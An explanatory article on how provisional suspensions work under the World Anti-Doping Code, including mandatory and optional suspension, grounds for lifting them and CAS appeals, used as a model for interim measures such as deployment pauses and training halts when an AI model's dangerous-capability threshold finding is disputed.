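# Provisional suspensions in anti-doping as a model for interim measures in AI disputes

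## What happens between a positive drug test and a final decision, and what is the AI counterpart?

A provisional suspension temporarily bars an athlete from sport before a tribunal makes a final decision. An anti-doping organisation, which tests athletes and brings cases against them, imposes it after a positive drug test or other evidence of doping. The suspension is nearly automatic for serious substances. An athlete who turns out to be innocent, or to have broken the rule through no fault of their own, may already have missed a championship.

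AI regulators could face a similar problem. Developers and outside evaluators test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a test suggests that a model has such an ability and the developer disagrees, the dispute will take time to settle. Until then, someone has to decide whether people may keep using the model and whether the developer may keep training it. Sports bodies have made this kind of interim decision under a common rulebook since 2004.

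### Who runs a doping case

That rulebook is the World Anti-Doping Code. *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025), a lecture for the United Nations, describes the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) as a private foundation under Swiss law, with its main office in Montreal. Governments and the sports movement fund and govern it in equal shares. WADA writes and maintains the Code, accredits about 30 laboratories and checks whether everyone else complies. It mostly leaves individual cases to others. Even when it orders a test, it hands the case to another organisation to pursue, though it keeps a right to appeal against the result.

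Anti-doping organisations do the daily work. They include national agencies, international federations such as World Athletics, and organisers of big events, such as the International Olympic Committee. The organisation that ordered a sample usually also runs any case that results from it.

The top tribunal is the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which the International Olympic Committee set up in 1984. After CAS, an athlete can go only to Switzerland's federal court, which Pavot notes exercises limited control.

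The details below come from WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* and its procedural companion, the *2027 International Standard for Results Management*. The 2027 Code applies from 1 January 2027, and the 2021 edition governs cases until then. The order of the stages is the same under both editions.

### From the sample to the last appeal

A runner gives a urine sample at home, between competitions. Any organisation with authority over her can ask for one anywhere, at any time. The sample goes into two containers, A and B. A laboratory opens the A sample and leaves the B sample sealed. WADA must have accredited or approved the laboratory, because no other laboratory's analysis can establish this particular violation.

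If the laboratory finds EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, it reports an "adverse analytical finding". For most substances any reported quantity is enough, but a few have a limit below which the laboratory reports nothing.

The anti-doping organisation then carries out an initial review. It checks whether the runner has a therapeutic use exemption, which is medical permission to use the substance, and whether an apparent departure from testing or laboratory standards caused the result. If the drug is permitted by one route but not another (inhaled but not swallowed, for example), the organisation also considers whether the permitted route explains the finding. This is mostly a check of paperwork, and the organisation can complete it without hearing the runner's side.

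If the review finds nothing, the organisation has 21 days from the laboratory's report to notify her, though a late notice does not invalidate the finding. The notice sets out the result and the penalties she may face. It also lists her options, which include requesting analysis of the B sample, watching the laboratory open it, asking for the documents behind the A result, and offering an explanation. She can also accept the violation and the proposed penalty immediately, which shortens the ban by a quarter. For a substance like EPO, the same notice imposes the provisional suspension, which starts that day.

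The laboratory then analyses the B sample if she or the organisation wants it analysed. WADA recommends doing this within about a month of the A result. If the two sides cannot agree on the arrangements within 20 days of her request, the laboratory goes ahead with an independent witness, who checks that nobody has tampered with the container. If the B result does not confirm the A result, the case for presence of the substance ends, along with any suspension based on it. The organisation may still pursue her for *using* the substance if it has other evidence. If she waives the B analysis and nobody else asks for it, the A result is sufficient proof.

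The organisation considers any explanation the athlete has given. If it still thinks she broke the rules, it sends her a letter of charge stating the rule, the facts and the proposed ban. She has at most 20 days to accept or contest the charge and the ban, barring exceptional circumstances, and the organisation may treat silence as acceptance.

A contested case goes to a hearing panel of one or three people, none of whom may work for the organisation or have taken part in the investigation. The organisation has to prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. A laboratory result often makes this easier, because under WADA's Code the panel presumes that approved analytical methods are scientifically valid and that an accredited laboratory followed its procedures. The runner can rebut the presumption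 about procedures by showing that the laboratory departed from the laboratory standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the finding. If the runner shows this, the organisation must prove that the departure did not cause the finding.

Either side can appeal, as can WADA and the international federation, so an acquittal may not be final. International-level athletes appeal directly to CAS, normally within 21 days of receiving the decision, while other athletes usually start with a national appeal body. CAS hears the whole case afresh and owes no deference to the first panel. The first decision stays in force until CAS rules, unless CAS orders otherwise.

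### Between the notice and the decision

The provisional suspension lasts from the notice until the final decision on the merits, unless someone lifts it earlier. In the runner's case, it starts before anyone opens the B sample or charges her, and she has no say beforehand. The organisation must impose it for what the Code calls non-specified substances. WADA's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026) gives EPO and testosterone as examples.

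A provisional suspension would affect her daily life in almost the same way as a ban. Under the same article of the Code, both forbid her to compete, coach other athletes or hold office in a sports body, in every sport whose governing body has signed the Code. A ban, or "period of ineligibility", follows a decision that she broke the rules, and it has a fixed term, with four years as the starting point for EPO. The provisional suspension follows a laboratory report and a paper review, and nobody can tell her on the first day how long it will last. The time she has already served is credited only if a ban follows.

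The case for suspending athletes before a verdict starts with strict liability, the rule that an athlete whose sample contains a prohibited substance has committed a violation whether or not she meant to, was careless, or even knew. A sound positive test therefore establishes most of the case, and the remaining argument is often about how the substance got there. But an athlete who proves "No Fault or Negligence", meaning that she could not have known or suspected she had taken the substance even with the utmost caution, receives no ban. So an organisation can be right about the violation and still have suspended someone who deserved no time out of sport.

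Under WADA's guideline, an organisation should reach a first decision within six months of the notice, except in complex cases or when delays are outside its control. WADA enforces this limit only against severe or repeated failures. A runner who receives her notice on 1 March could miss the whole summer season even if the organisation meets the limit, and an appeal would take longer.

Nobody can fully repair a wrong guess afterwards, either. If the runner keeps competing and then loses her case, officials can strike out her results and take back her medals, but they can't give a place in the final to the woman she knocked out in the semi-final. If she sits out and then wins her case, nobody will restage the race. When officials remove an athlete from an event and her B sample then fails to confirm the A result, the Code lets her rejoin only if this is still possible "without otherwise affecting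 the Event".

### What would count as a positive test for an AI model

AI's closest counterpart to a prohibited list is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or limits apply to a model. Developers set these thresholds in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Roughly, a model reaches it when it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before deploying such a model. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

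The definitive test of whether a model is over such a line would be to let novices try to build a weapon with its help, so evaluators use proxies instead. They ask the model questions about laboratory technique, set it tasks that resemble steps in the dangerous process, and have specialists probe it. They may also compare how well people perform a similar but harmless task with and without the model. The April 2025 framework describes automated tests, with scores fixed in advance as warning signs, followed by deeper investigations to check what the scores mean. A *threshold finding* is an evaluator's or regulator's conclusion, based on this evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold.

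An AI evaluation result is weaker evidence than a laboratory report of EPO. Finding EPO in an athlete's sample is itself the violation, while an evaluator has to infer from test scores what a stranger could do with the model outside the test. That leaves more room for honest disagreement, and a developer can contest a finding in at least three ways.

It can argue that **the test was flawed**. For example, the questions and answers may have leaked into the training data, so that a high score reflected memory, or the grading software may have marked bad answers as good. This resembles the runner's complaint about a departure from laboratory standards. An evaluator can rerun a model any number of times, whereas a urine sample runs out. But repeating a test mostly catches mistakes in how it was carried out. If the test itself measures the wrong thing, the second run will be wrong in the same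 way.

It can accept the scores and argue that **the evaluator misread them**. A model might do very well on virology exam questions and still be of little use to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying. Doping cases leave less room for this argument because, for most substances, presence alone is a violation. The asthma drug salbutamol is one exception. An athlete with too much of it in her urine can take part in a controlled study to show that the reading, though accurate, came from a permitted inhaled dose.

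Or it can concede the ability and argue that **safeguards make it harmless**: the model refuses dangerous requests, filters catch what it fails to refuse, and only vetted customers get access. The loose parallel in sport is the therapeutic use exemption, where everyone agrees that the substance is present and the dispute is over whether that matters. An organisation can check a database for an exemption before it notifies the athlete, but it is much harder to establish whether determined users can get past the filters, and that may be the main dispute.

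### Pausing use and halting training

An *interim measure* is a temporary order or restriction that applies while a dispute is undecided, such as a provisional suspension or a court's temporary injunction. For an AI model, a regulator could use such a measure to stop either of two quite different things.

Deployment means making a finished model available for use. A deployment pause temporarily stops or limits that access, and can apply to everyone, to some customers, or only to the dangerous functions. Training is the computation that makes a model more capable, and a training halt temporarily stops that computation. Filters and customer checks affect what outsiders can do with a model, so they are a natural reply to a proposed deployment pause. They are a much weaker reply to a proposed training halt, because the worry there may be about what the model will become or what happens if someone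 steals it.

Sport also separates roles that AI developers tend to combine. A laboratory reports on the runner's sample, a separate body brings the case, an independent panel hears it, and CAS can overturn the panel's decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations to the company's leadership, which made the final decision. A company working this way can pause its own model, but if it disagrees with an outside evaluator, nobody else can impose a pause under its framework until the matter is settled.

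The World Anti-Doping Code is backed by a treaty, the UNESCO convention against doping in sport. Pavot counts 192 states that have joined the convention, which commits them to putting the Code's principles into effect at home. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI contains a comparable procedure for restricting a model while a threshold finding is in dispute, though some domestic and European Union laws allow an authority to intervene early.

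Sport has had to decide who bears the risk of error before a case is decided, and for AI that question is still largely open. With a serious substance, sport puts most of that risk on the athlete, who loses the season even if the finding turns out to be wrong. Without a suspension, her rivals would bear it. Pausing a model that is in fact safe harms its developer and the people who depend on it. If a dangerous model stays available, it could harm members of the public who have never heard of the dispute.

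## When is an athlete suspended automatically, and when is it a choice?

An anti-doping organisation that receives a positive test for EPO must suspend the athlete. If the test is positive for a diuretic, the organisation can suspend her or let her keep competing while the case runs. Under Article 7.4 of the 2027 Code, whether suspension is mandatory depends on the kind of substance involved. WADA classifies each substance in the Prohibited List, which it reviews every year, so the classification is set before anyone gives a sample.

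### The mandatory class

Under WADA's 2027 text, suspension is mandatory after an adverse analytical finding for any prohibited substance or method outside three exempt groups:

- *specified substances*, which an athlete is more likely to have taken for reasons other than doping (diuretics can mask other drugs, for example, but they also contaminate ordinary medicines);
- *specified methods*, the equivalent group among prohibited procedures;
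- *substances of abuse*, such as cocaine, which people often take for reasons that have nothing to do with sport.

All other banned substances are "non-specified", including EPO, testosterone and the heart drug trimetazidine, which a laboratory found in a sample from the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva. Under *Article 7* of the New Zealand Sport Integrity Commission's rules, the commission "shall" suspend an athlete for a non-specified substance and "may" suspend in other cases. International federations, event organisers and bodies that pick teams must also include the automatic suspension in their own rules.

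An athlete can face mandatory suspension even when no laboratory has found a banned substance in her samples. Anti-doping organisations keep a long-term record, called an athlete biological passport, of an athlete's blood values and other markers. A pattern that points to doping can lead to an "adverse passport finding". Because this is an inference, three experts review the record before the finding becomes official. The organisation must suspend the athlete when it sends the letter of charge, by which time she has normally had a chance to explain the pattern. It may choose to suspend her earlier.

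### What the organisation must check first

Under its rules, New Zealand's commission must finish its internal review before it can impose any suspension on its own authority. WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* describes the review of a laboratory finding. The anti-doping organisation checks WADA's database and asks other bodies whether the athlete has a therapeutic use exemption. If she has one, the organisation checks that she kept to its terms. It also reviews the paperwork from the sample collection, and the laboratory's file if it is already available, to see whether a departure from the standards caused the result. If the paperwork suggests that she took the drug by a permitted route, the organisation must ask an expert whether the result is consistent with that route.

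The review does not cover whether the athlete meant to dope, whether she was careless, or what the B sample contains. Suppose an organisation can already see that several athletes tested positive because of one contaminated source. Under WADA's standard, it should point this out in each athlete's notice, but if the substance is non-specified, the notice still suspends the athlete.

### From "promptly" to the first notice

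WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, which governs cases until 31 December 2026, has a looser timetable. An organisation must impose a mandatory suspension "promptly upon or after" its review and notice. It must also offer the athlete either an expedited full hearing or a provisional hearing, a short hearing about the suspension alone, held before the suspension or soon afterwards.

WADA admits in its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* that "in practice, 'promptly' often turned out to be a long time." An athlete could know about her positive test and keep competing until the organisation suspended her. From 1 January 2027, the suspension comes with the first notice, and the organisation no longer has to offer a provisional hearing. Instead, the athlete has to apply to have the suspension lifted. WADA reports that both athletes and organisations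 support this, partly because the athlete can make her first challenge quickly and in her own language.

The 2027 Code still uses the word "promptly", but now to describe how fast officials must decide the athlete's application. If they are slow, she stays suspended during the delay, whereas under the old rule she often kept competing.

The change also does not address delays before the notice. If an organisation misses the 21-day limit for sending it, WADA can respond only through its compliance programme. The laboratory may need weeks before that. *The Court of Arbitration for Sport's Decision in IOC v. Valieva* reports that officials took Valieva's sample on 25 December 2021 and that the result came on 7 February 2022, after she had skated in the Olympic team event. A rule about what happens on notification could not have kept her out of that event.

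### Why cocaine left the mandatory class

The 2021 Code has no general exemption for substances of abuse, so a positive test for cocaine triggers a mandatory suspension, even though the eventual ban can be very short. An athlete who shows that she took the drug out of competition and for reasons unrelated to her performance is banned for three months, which can be reduced to one if she completes an approved treatment programme.

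Organisations told WADA that they struggled to run a case and impose a provisional suspension when the ban was only one month, according to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of the second draft. Their concern is reasonable, because an organisation that takes the full six months WADA's guideline allows for a first decision could keep an athlete out for six times as long as the ban she deserves.

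Under the 2021 Code, an athlete could get the suspension removed by establishing, in her own case, that she was entitled to the shorter ban. The 2027 Code exempts the whole group from automatic suspension at the start. It also replaces the one-to-three-month range with a flat two months for a first violation of this kind, and no longer requires treatment. An organisation can still suspend a cocaine user before the decision if it sees a reason to.

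### When officials can choose

Article 7.4.2 makes suspension optional for the three exempt groups and for violations that don't depend on a laboratory result, such as dodging a test, tampering with a sample or trafficking. A signatory, meaning a body that has accepted the Code, may adopt rules that let it impose a suspension in these cases as early as the first notice. The evidence can range from a confession to one witness's word, so a single automatic rule would be hard to write.

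WADA gives organisations very little guidance on how to choose. It tells them to consider all the facts and evidence, and to keep in mind that an athlete who goes on competing may later lose her results, prizes and titles. That can be a reason to let her compete, since officials can correct the results afterwards, or to suspend her, since each extra race adds a result they may have to undo.

Arbitrators have described the competing interests more fully. *A Gap or Lacuna in the World Anti-Doping Code*, an article on the Valieva ruling, reproduces a panel's reasoning in the case of an athlete hoping to compete at the 2016 Rio Olympics. The panel weighed the athlete's interest in competing for a medal against the interests of rivals, who might miss their moment on the podium if the athlete won and then lost the doping case. It also gave weight to the sport's image. An official with discretion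 could weigh the same interests, but the Code does not rank them, so two organisations could reach opposite decisions on similar facts.

### Suspending oneself

An athlete who isn't already suspended can voluntarily accept a suspension in writing under Article 7.4.4. The reason to do so is that time under a formal suspension counts towards any later ban, but simply staying away from races does not, even if her team has dropped her.

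In a laboratory case, an athlete can accept a provisional suspension until ten days after the B sample result or her waiver of the B analysis. In other cases, the ten days run from the notice of the alleged violation. If she has not competed again by the end of the ten days, she can still accept until she does. Coaches and other non-athletes have only the ten days. WADA specifies that acceptance is not an admission and that nobody may draw an adverse inference from it.

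Suppose a runner tests positive for a specified substance and the organisation does not suspend her. She voluntarily accepts a suspension on 1 May, and on 1 November a panel bans her for two years. The six months she has already served count towards the ban, so she can return 18 months after the decision. She could have withdrawn her acceptance at any time, but if she had done so in September to run in a championship, she would have lost credit for all four months served, and her championship result would probably have been disqualified. The rule discourages athletes from sitting out only the months with few important races.

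### If the B sample disagrees

A mandatory suspension begins before anyone has analysed the B sample, so a laboratory error in the A sample keeps an innocent athlete suspended for at least the weeks between the two results. If the B result does not confirm the A result, Article 7.4.5 requires the organisation to end the suspension for *presence* of the substance.

The organisation may still charge her with *use* of the substance, and WADA lets it include the A result in its evidence. Suspension is no longer automatic after the failed confirmation, but the organisation can choose to keep it in place, or impose it again, on the basis of the new charge.

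This safeguard helps few athletes. In a comment to the 2021 Code, WADA calls it a "rare circumstance" for the B sample to contradict the A sample. The second analysis can catch a laboratory mistake, but it doesn't help an athlete who unknowingly swallowed a contaminated supplement, because both bottles are filled from the same urine sample.

### What a suspended athlete cannot do, and where

Article 10.14.1 bars a suspended athlete from any activity, including training, that a signatory, one of its member bodies or a club organises, authorises or funds. She also can't take part in a professional league or a government-funded competition, even if its organiser never signed the Code. She can't take money from a sports body, though a club that employs her as an athlete may keep paying her under her contract.

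WADA gives examples of what suspended athletes may still do. A distance runner may run with friends, including other elite athletes. A swimmer may use a separate lane in the pool where the national team trains, as long as the swimmer takes no part in the team's session. A personal sponsor can keep paying an athlete if no sports body arranged the payments. A runner could keep fit under these rules, but a player in a team sport would find it much harder. Athletes serving a final ban can return to training with their team for the last two months or the last quarter of the ban, whichever is shorter. A provisional suspension has no such window and no fixed end date from which to count back.

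Article 15.1.1.1 gives the suspension automatic effect in every sport under the Code. It binds other signatories, without a separate decision by any of them, as soon as they learn of it or it appears in WADA's database, whichever happens first. Our runner can't switch to competitive cycling or enter a race abroad. If she thinks the suspension is improper, her dispute is with the organisation that imposed it, since the others are only carrying it out. A suspension imposed by the organiser of a major event also continues after the event closes if it hasn't ended by then.

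If a ban follows, Article 10.13 gives the athlete credit for the time she has already been suspended. For example, if her suspension began on 1 March and a panel imposes a four-year ban on 1 September, the ban ends four years after 1 March. If she breaks the suspension by competing, she loses all the credit and her results from those competitions. The penalty for breaking a final ban is harsher, because officials can add a second ban as long as the first.

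A provisional suspension also may not last longer than the longest ban available for the violation. For EPO, that limit is at least four years, so it gives little protection to an athlete who ends up with a short ban or none.

### When an organisation wants to drop the case

An organisation could avoid imposing an automatic suspension by never treating the positive test as a case. The new Article 7.8 addresses this. It came out of a report by Eric Cottier, an independent prosecutor who reviewed how WADA had handled a case involving Chinese swimmers, which their national agency closed without suspending them.

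The article applies once an organisation has finished its initial review without finding an exemption or any other reason not to proceed. If it still wants to close the case, it must first notify the athlete and impose the suspension if the substance requires one. Then it must promptly ask an outside specialist, the Independent Review Expert, whether "public policy or other compelling reasons" justify leaving the normal process. The expert must also consider the effect on clean athletes. WADA and everyone else with a right of appeal get a copy of the request.

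The expert works from documents, with no oral hearing, and generally gives an opinion within 20 days of receiving the full file in English. The organisation has up to three weeks to supply translations, so the two steps together can take about six weeks. The athletes may be suspended throughout, although WADA asks for a faster process when they are.

The expert's opinion is only a recommendation. The organisation makes the final decision, and anyone with a right of appeal can take it straight to CAS. If the organisation drops the case against the expert's advice, or without asking for it, and CAS later finds a violation, the organisation must pay the other side's costs and reasonable legal fees, and may face compliance proceedings.

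WADA wants this route kept for cases in which most people involved would find the normal process "unjustified and unconscionable". Its example is a group of athletes who probably all took in the substance from one contaminated source and have a reasonable chance of establishing No Fault or Negligence. In the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, WADA refers to earlier cases of clenbuterol, a growth promoter that athletes in Mexico and China could pick up from meat, and says it now expects even cases like those to go mostly through the normal process. Organisations can still make an exception for a group of athletes who are very likely blameless, but they can no longer do so in private or before suspending anyone.

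### Deciding in advance how much discretion officials have

WADA classifies each substance by a general judgement of how suspicious it is, and that judgement affects both what happens on the day of the notice and who carries the burden of proof on intent at the hearing. For a non-specified substance, the ban starts at four years and the athlete has to show that she did not dope intentionally. For a specified substance, it starts at two years, and the organisation has to prove intent if it wants four. Athletes can't challenge WADA's decision to put a substance on the list.

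One reason to settle this in advance is that the officials handling a case may not be neutral, since national agencies often deal with their own country's stars. WADA acknowledges that some people in anti-doping still fear that others favour their own top athletes, and that an investigation in Russia proved such a fear right. In its comment on bans, WADA similarly notes that flexibility has often looked like a chance for some organisations to be lenient with dopers. If a national agency must suspend a medal favourite, nobody can pressure it to decide otherwise.

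The main argument for mandatory suspension in the legal literature is that it protects rivals. *A Gap or Lacuna in the World Anti-Doping Code* quotes a textbook by Lewis and Taylor to the effect that nobody can compensate a clean athlete whose place a doper has taken. But nobody can compensate a wrongly suspended athlete for a lost championship either, so the argument favours suspension only if positive tests in the mandatory class usually end in bans. This is more plausible for EPO than for a substance found in meat or medicines, and the exemption for specified substances roughly allows for that difference.

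Critics object that the system treats athletes as guilty until they prove their innocence, a complaint that the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* links to strict liability. The complaint seems overstated about the violation itself, because the offence is the presence of the substance, and an accredited laboratory has reported it. It is stronger about punishment, because a suspended athlete already lives under the conditions of a ban that she may turn out not to deserve.

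Automatic suspension is much harder to defend when the decision comes slowly. *Examining procedural fairness in anti-doping disputes*, a comparison of India, Canada and New Zealand, points out that elite careers are short and a slow case can keep an athlete out for longer than her eventual ban. In the Indian cases, the time from notice to decision was about 421 days when the athlete had a lawyer and 88 days when she didn't. The Canadian figures were 155 and 98. Lawyers may not be the cause, since athletes with complicated cases are probably more likely to hire them. Still, 421 days is more than twice WADA's six-month guideline, and an athlete suspended for all of it who then received a one-year ban would have been out eight weeks too long. *The quest for harmonisation in anti-doping* discusses Indian cases that took 1,000 days from the test to a first decision.

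An AI regulator that borrowed this design would have to decide, before any dispute arose, which capability thresholds trigger an automatic stop when a model is found to cross them and which leave the choice to officials. Most threshold findings would resemble an adverse passport finding more than a laboratory report of EPO, because evaluators infer a dangerous ability from a pattern of test results. The Code delays mandatory suspension for passport findings until three experts have reviewed the record and the organisation is ready to bring a charge.

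## How can an athlete get a provisional suspension lifted?

A suspended runner who wants to race before the final decision has to show that her case is likely to end well for her. Article 7.4.1 of the 2027 Code lists four grounds for lifting a mandatory suspension. All four depend on how the case will end, and none covers what she would lose by missing a championship.

### The four grounds

Under WADA's 2027 text, the anti-doping organisation, or an arbitrator on appeal, may lift a mandatory suspension if the case is likely to end in one of these ways:

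- a finding that the athlete committed no violation;
- a finding of No Fault or Negligence;
- a reprimand with no ban, because the substance came from a contaminated source;
- a ban that she has already outlasted, judged by the length the organisation asked for in its letter of charge.

The first ground suits an athlete who can challenge the laboratory result, for instance by pointing to a serious departure from the laboratory standard.

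Under the second ground, the athlete has to predict a finding of No Fault, which is rare. According to the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, WADA reviewed about 3,000 cases a year between 2021 and 2024, and fewer than 19 a year, or less than one per cent, ended in that finding.

Athletes with honest explanations can still fail to show No Fault. The Independent Tribunal (2024) that heard the case of the tennis player Jannik Sinner reviewed several earlier CAS rulings. In one, the cross-country skier Therese Johaug had used a cream from her doctor, an experienced sports physician who assured her it contained nothing prohibited. The cream contained the steroid clostebol, and its packaging carried an anti-doping warning. CAS refused to find No Fault because she should have checked for herself. The tennis player Sara Errani also failed after her mother's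 medicine got into a family meal, because her mother kept the tablets close to where she cooked and one had fallen out of the box before. Another tennis player, Richard Gasquet, succeeded because he had absorbed cocaine by kissing a woman he had just met and had no reason to suspect she had taken any.

Johaug and Errani were both found at fault in the final rulings on their cases. To get a suspension lifted on this ground, an athlete has to show that the final ruling is likely to be No Fault. An athlete with a story like Johaug's would have great difficulty showing this, even if everybody believed her.

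The third ground is broader than it used to be, because WADA now covers contaminated *sources* as well as contaminated products. For example, an athlete can rely on intimate contact with another person, or on an object that the other person had handled. But the penalty for a contaminated-source violation ranges from a reprimand to a two-year ban, and this ground applies only if a reprimand alone is likely. A runner who was a little careless with a supplement and can expect a six-month ban stays suspended.

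The fourth ground does not help her much either. She can't use it until the organisation has charged her and she has been suspended for longer than the ban it proposes. If it asks for four years, she has to wait more than four years, even if she expects a ban of six months. The ground is more useful when the organisation proposes a short ban. Under the 2027 Code, an athlete who had a genuine medical need for a banned drug but never applied for an exemption can receive a flat two-month ban. If the organisation charges her on that basis, she can ask to return after more than two months, even if nobody has scheduled a hearing.

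An athlete under an *optional* suspension can use the same procedure to ask for it to be lifted. WADA lists no grounds for these cases, but she would presumably argue that the organisation that suspended her should have used its discretion differently.

### What "likely" means

In a comment to the article, WADA defines "likely" as a well-founded assertion. The standard is "somewhat less than balance of probability", but a merely possible or plausible explanation falls well short of it. The athlete must also support her assertion with concrete evidence.

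The standard for lifting a suspension is lower than the balance of probability, which means more likely than not. An athlete can therefore meet it with a prediction that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This is an odd use of the word "likely", but the rule is defensible because she may be applying within days of the notice, before she has the laboratory's documents or the results of tests on her supplements. At the final hearing, an athlete who pleads No Fault must prove on the balance of probability how the substance entered her body. If WADA required the same proof on the application, she could miss the season while gathering the evidence.

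A scientist's opinion that an athlete's innocent explanation is plausible will not be enough on its own. Often the scientist can tell a panel only that the explanation is consistent with the amount in the sample. A trace of a steroid, for example, may come from somebody else's skin cream or from a deliberate course of injections that has almost left the body. The athlete also needs evidence that links the explanation to her, such as a receipt, a laboratory analysis of the product or a statement from the person who used it.

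### How the 2021 rules differ

Until 31 December 2026, an athlete has fewer ways to get a suspension lifted. WADA's 2021 Code lets a hearing panel remove a mandatory suspension only if the violation is likely to have involved a contaminated product, or if it involved a substance of abuse such as cocaine and the athlete has shown that she qualifies for the shorter ban. A likely finding of No Fault or of no violation is not a ground for removing it.

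The old contaminated-product ground is more generous than its replacement in one way, though. Under the 2021 text, the athlete has to show only that a contaminated product was the likely cause. From 2027 she must also show that she is likely to get a reprimand rather than a ban. WADA's guide leaves out this second requirement when it describes the new ground as "a likely Contaminated Source". The 2027 Code helps athletes who did nothing wrong, but some careless athletes may stay suspended when a panel could have lifted their suspensions under the 2021 rules.

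The 2021 Code also bars an athlete from appealing if the panel rejects her argument about a contaminated product, although it generally requires organisations to offer an expedited appeal against a provisional suspension. One panel's view of a supplement can therefore decide whether she competes that season. The 2027 Code removes this bar.

### The application and the appeal

Under the 2027 rules, the runner must apply to the organisation that suspended her before she can go to CAS. If it refuses, her next step depends on which of two models permitted by WADA the organisation has adopted in its rules. Under one, the organisation alone decides, and she can then go to CAS. Under the other, she can take the application either to the hearing panel that would hear her main case or directly to CAS. If the panel refuses, she can still appeal to CAS.

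Some organisations have no power to lift a suspension, so their athletes apply directly to the hearing panel. If the organiser of a major event imposed the suspension and the event has finished, the athlete can apply to the panel that the international federation sets up to complete the case. That panel can also consider lifting the suspension on its own initiative.

The Code sets no deadline in days for these early decisions, so if an organisation takes three weeks to decide an application, the athlete can miss a championship while waiting.

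A single arbitrator decides the appeal at CAS, instead of the usual panel of three. The athlete must appeal within 21 days of receiving the decision, or of receiving the complete case file if she asks for it in time. CAS will not admit the appeal unless she notifies WADA. WADA can ask to join the case within ten days of being told about the other side's answer.

Under Article 7.4.3, a dispute about the suspension does not justify any delay in the main case. Without this rule, an athlete whose suspension had been lifted would have a reason to prolong the appeal while she kept competing, and an organisation with a weak case could use the appeal to keep her suspended longer. But the rule also means that she has to prepare arguments for both disputes at once.

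### Why every athlete can now reach CAS

The route to CAS is open to all athletes partly because of a legal opinion by Michael Beloff, a British barrister. Sport Resolutions' *WADA shares final drafts of the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* describes him as a consultant to WADA and a member of its own panel of arbitrators. (Sport Resolutions is a dispute-resolution service in London that also provides tribunals for tennis.)

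Beloff reviewed the draft Code for its effect on human rights and relied on "equality of arms", the principle that neither side in a dispute should have a serious procedural advantage. According to the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, he reasoned that if WADA has a final right of appeal to CAS, every athlete must have one too, for provisional suspensions as well as final decisions. The right to appeal a national body's final ruling to CAS is new for athletes below international level.

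His opinion reached the drafters well after the second round of consultation had closed, and they worried about the cost. National agencies, WADA and the federations may have to pay for CAS appeals that they would not have faced before. The sole arbitrator and the ban on delaying the main case help limit that cost.

Only the athlete may appeal against a decision to impose a suspension. Several bodies may appeal against a decision to lift one or not to impose one: the other party to the case, the international federation, the national agencies of the countries where the athlete lives or holds nationality or a licence, WADA and, if the decision may affect the Olympic Games, the International Olympic Committee. None of these bodies has to go through the organisation's internal stages first. The athlete's rivals, whom the suspension is supposed to protect, have no right of appeal.

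WADA can appeal until 21 days after the last day anyone else could have, so a decision to lift a suspension stays open to challenge for at least about six weeks. The athlete can compete during that time but can't be sure the decision will last.

### The general test for temporary relief

CAS has its own test for temporary orders, in Rule R37 of its procedural rules, which applies across sport, including to disputes about transfers or team selection. The arbitrator considers whether the applicant needs the order to avoid irreparable harm, how likely her claim is to succeed, and whether her interests outweigh the other side's. In an urgent case, CAS can make the order before hearing the other side, as long as it hears them afterwards.

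This test serves a different purpose from the Code's four grounds. Suppose the organisation refuses the runner's application and she appeals to CAS nine days before the world championships. The arbitrator has to decide whether one of the four grounds applies. If he can't do that in time, she can ask under Rule R37 for a temporary order that lets her run until he decides. Otherwise, the suspension stays in force during the appeal.

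It is less clear how far the general test should loosen the Code's own rule. Almost any athlete suspended on the eve of a championship can plead irreparable harm. If irreparable harm and the balance of interests were enough, CAS would turn a mandatory suspension into a discretionary one. But if the test never applied, an athlete's right of appeal could be useless, because the championship would be over before anyone ruled. A sensible way to reconcile the two is to read "likely to succeed" as likely to establish one of the four grounds. An athlete with a great deal to lose but no evidence of how the drug got into her body would then fail.

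Arbitrators have sometimes looked beyond the Code's grounds. The panel that let Kamila Valieva skate at the 2022 Winter Olympics took irreparable harm into account after finding a gap in the rules for athletes of her age.

An AI regulator that had paused a model would face a similar choice. If it copied the Code, it would end the pause when the developer showed that the threshold finding was likely to be overturned. If it copied Rule R37, it would also ask who would be hurt, and how badly, if that prediction was wrong. Sport can leave this question out of its four grounds because the harm from wrongly lifting a suspension is much the same in every case. An athlete competes who should not have, and officials correct the results later. With AI models, the harm could range from trivial to catastrophic depending on the threshold, so leaving the question out would be much harder to justify.

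### Jannik Sinner's two suspensions

Sinner's case shows how fast an application can go when nobody opposes it. He gave a urine sample on 10 March 2024, after a match at Indian Wells in California, and another on 18 March, before the Miami Open. Both contained a breakdown product of clostebol, a non-specified substance. The laboratory measured 121 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per millilitre in the first sample and 122 in the second, or 86 and 76 after adjusting for how concentrated the urine was.

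The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which runs the sport's anti-doping programme, notified Sinner of the first result on 4 April and suspended him immediately. He filed an urgent application the same day. According to Sport Resolutions' *International Tennis Integrity Agency v Jannik Sinner* (2024), Mark Hovell, the independent chair who decided the application, lifted the suspension on 5 April. On 17 April the ITIA notified Sinner of the second result and suspended him again. He applied the same day, and Hovell lifted that suspension too. Hovell decided both applications on written documents, without an oral hearing.

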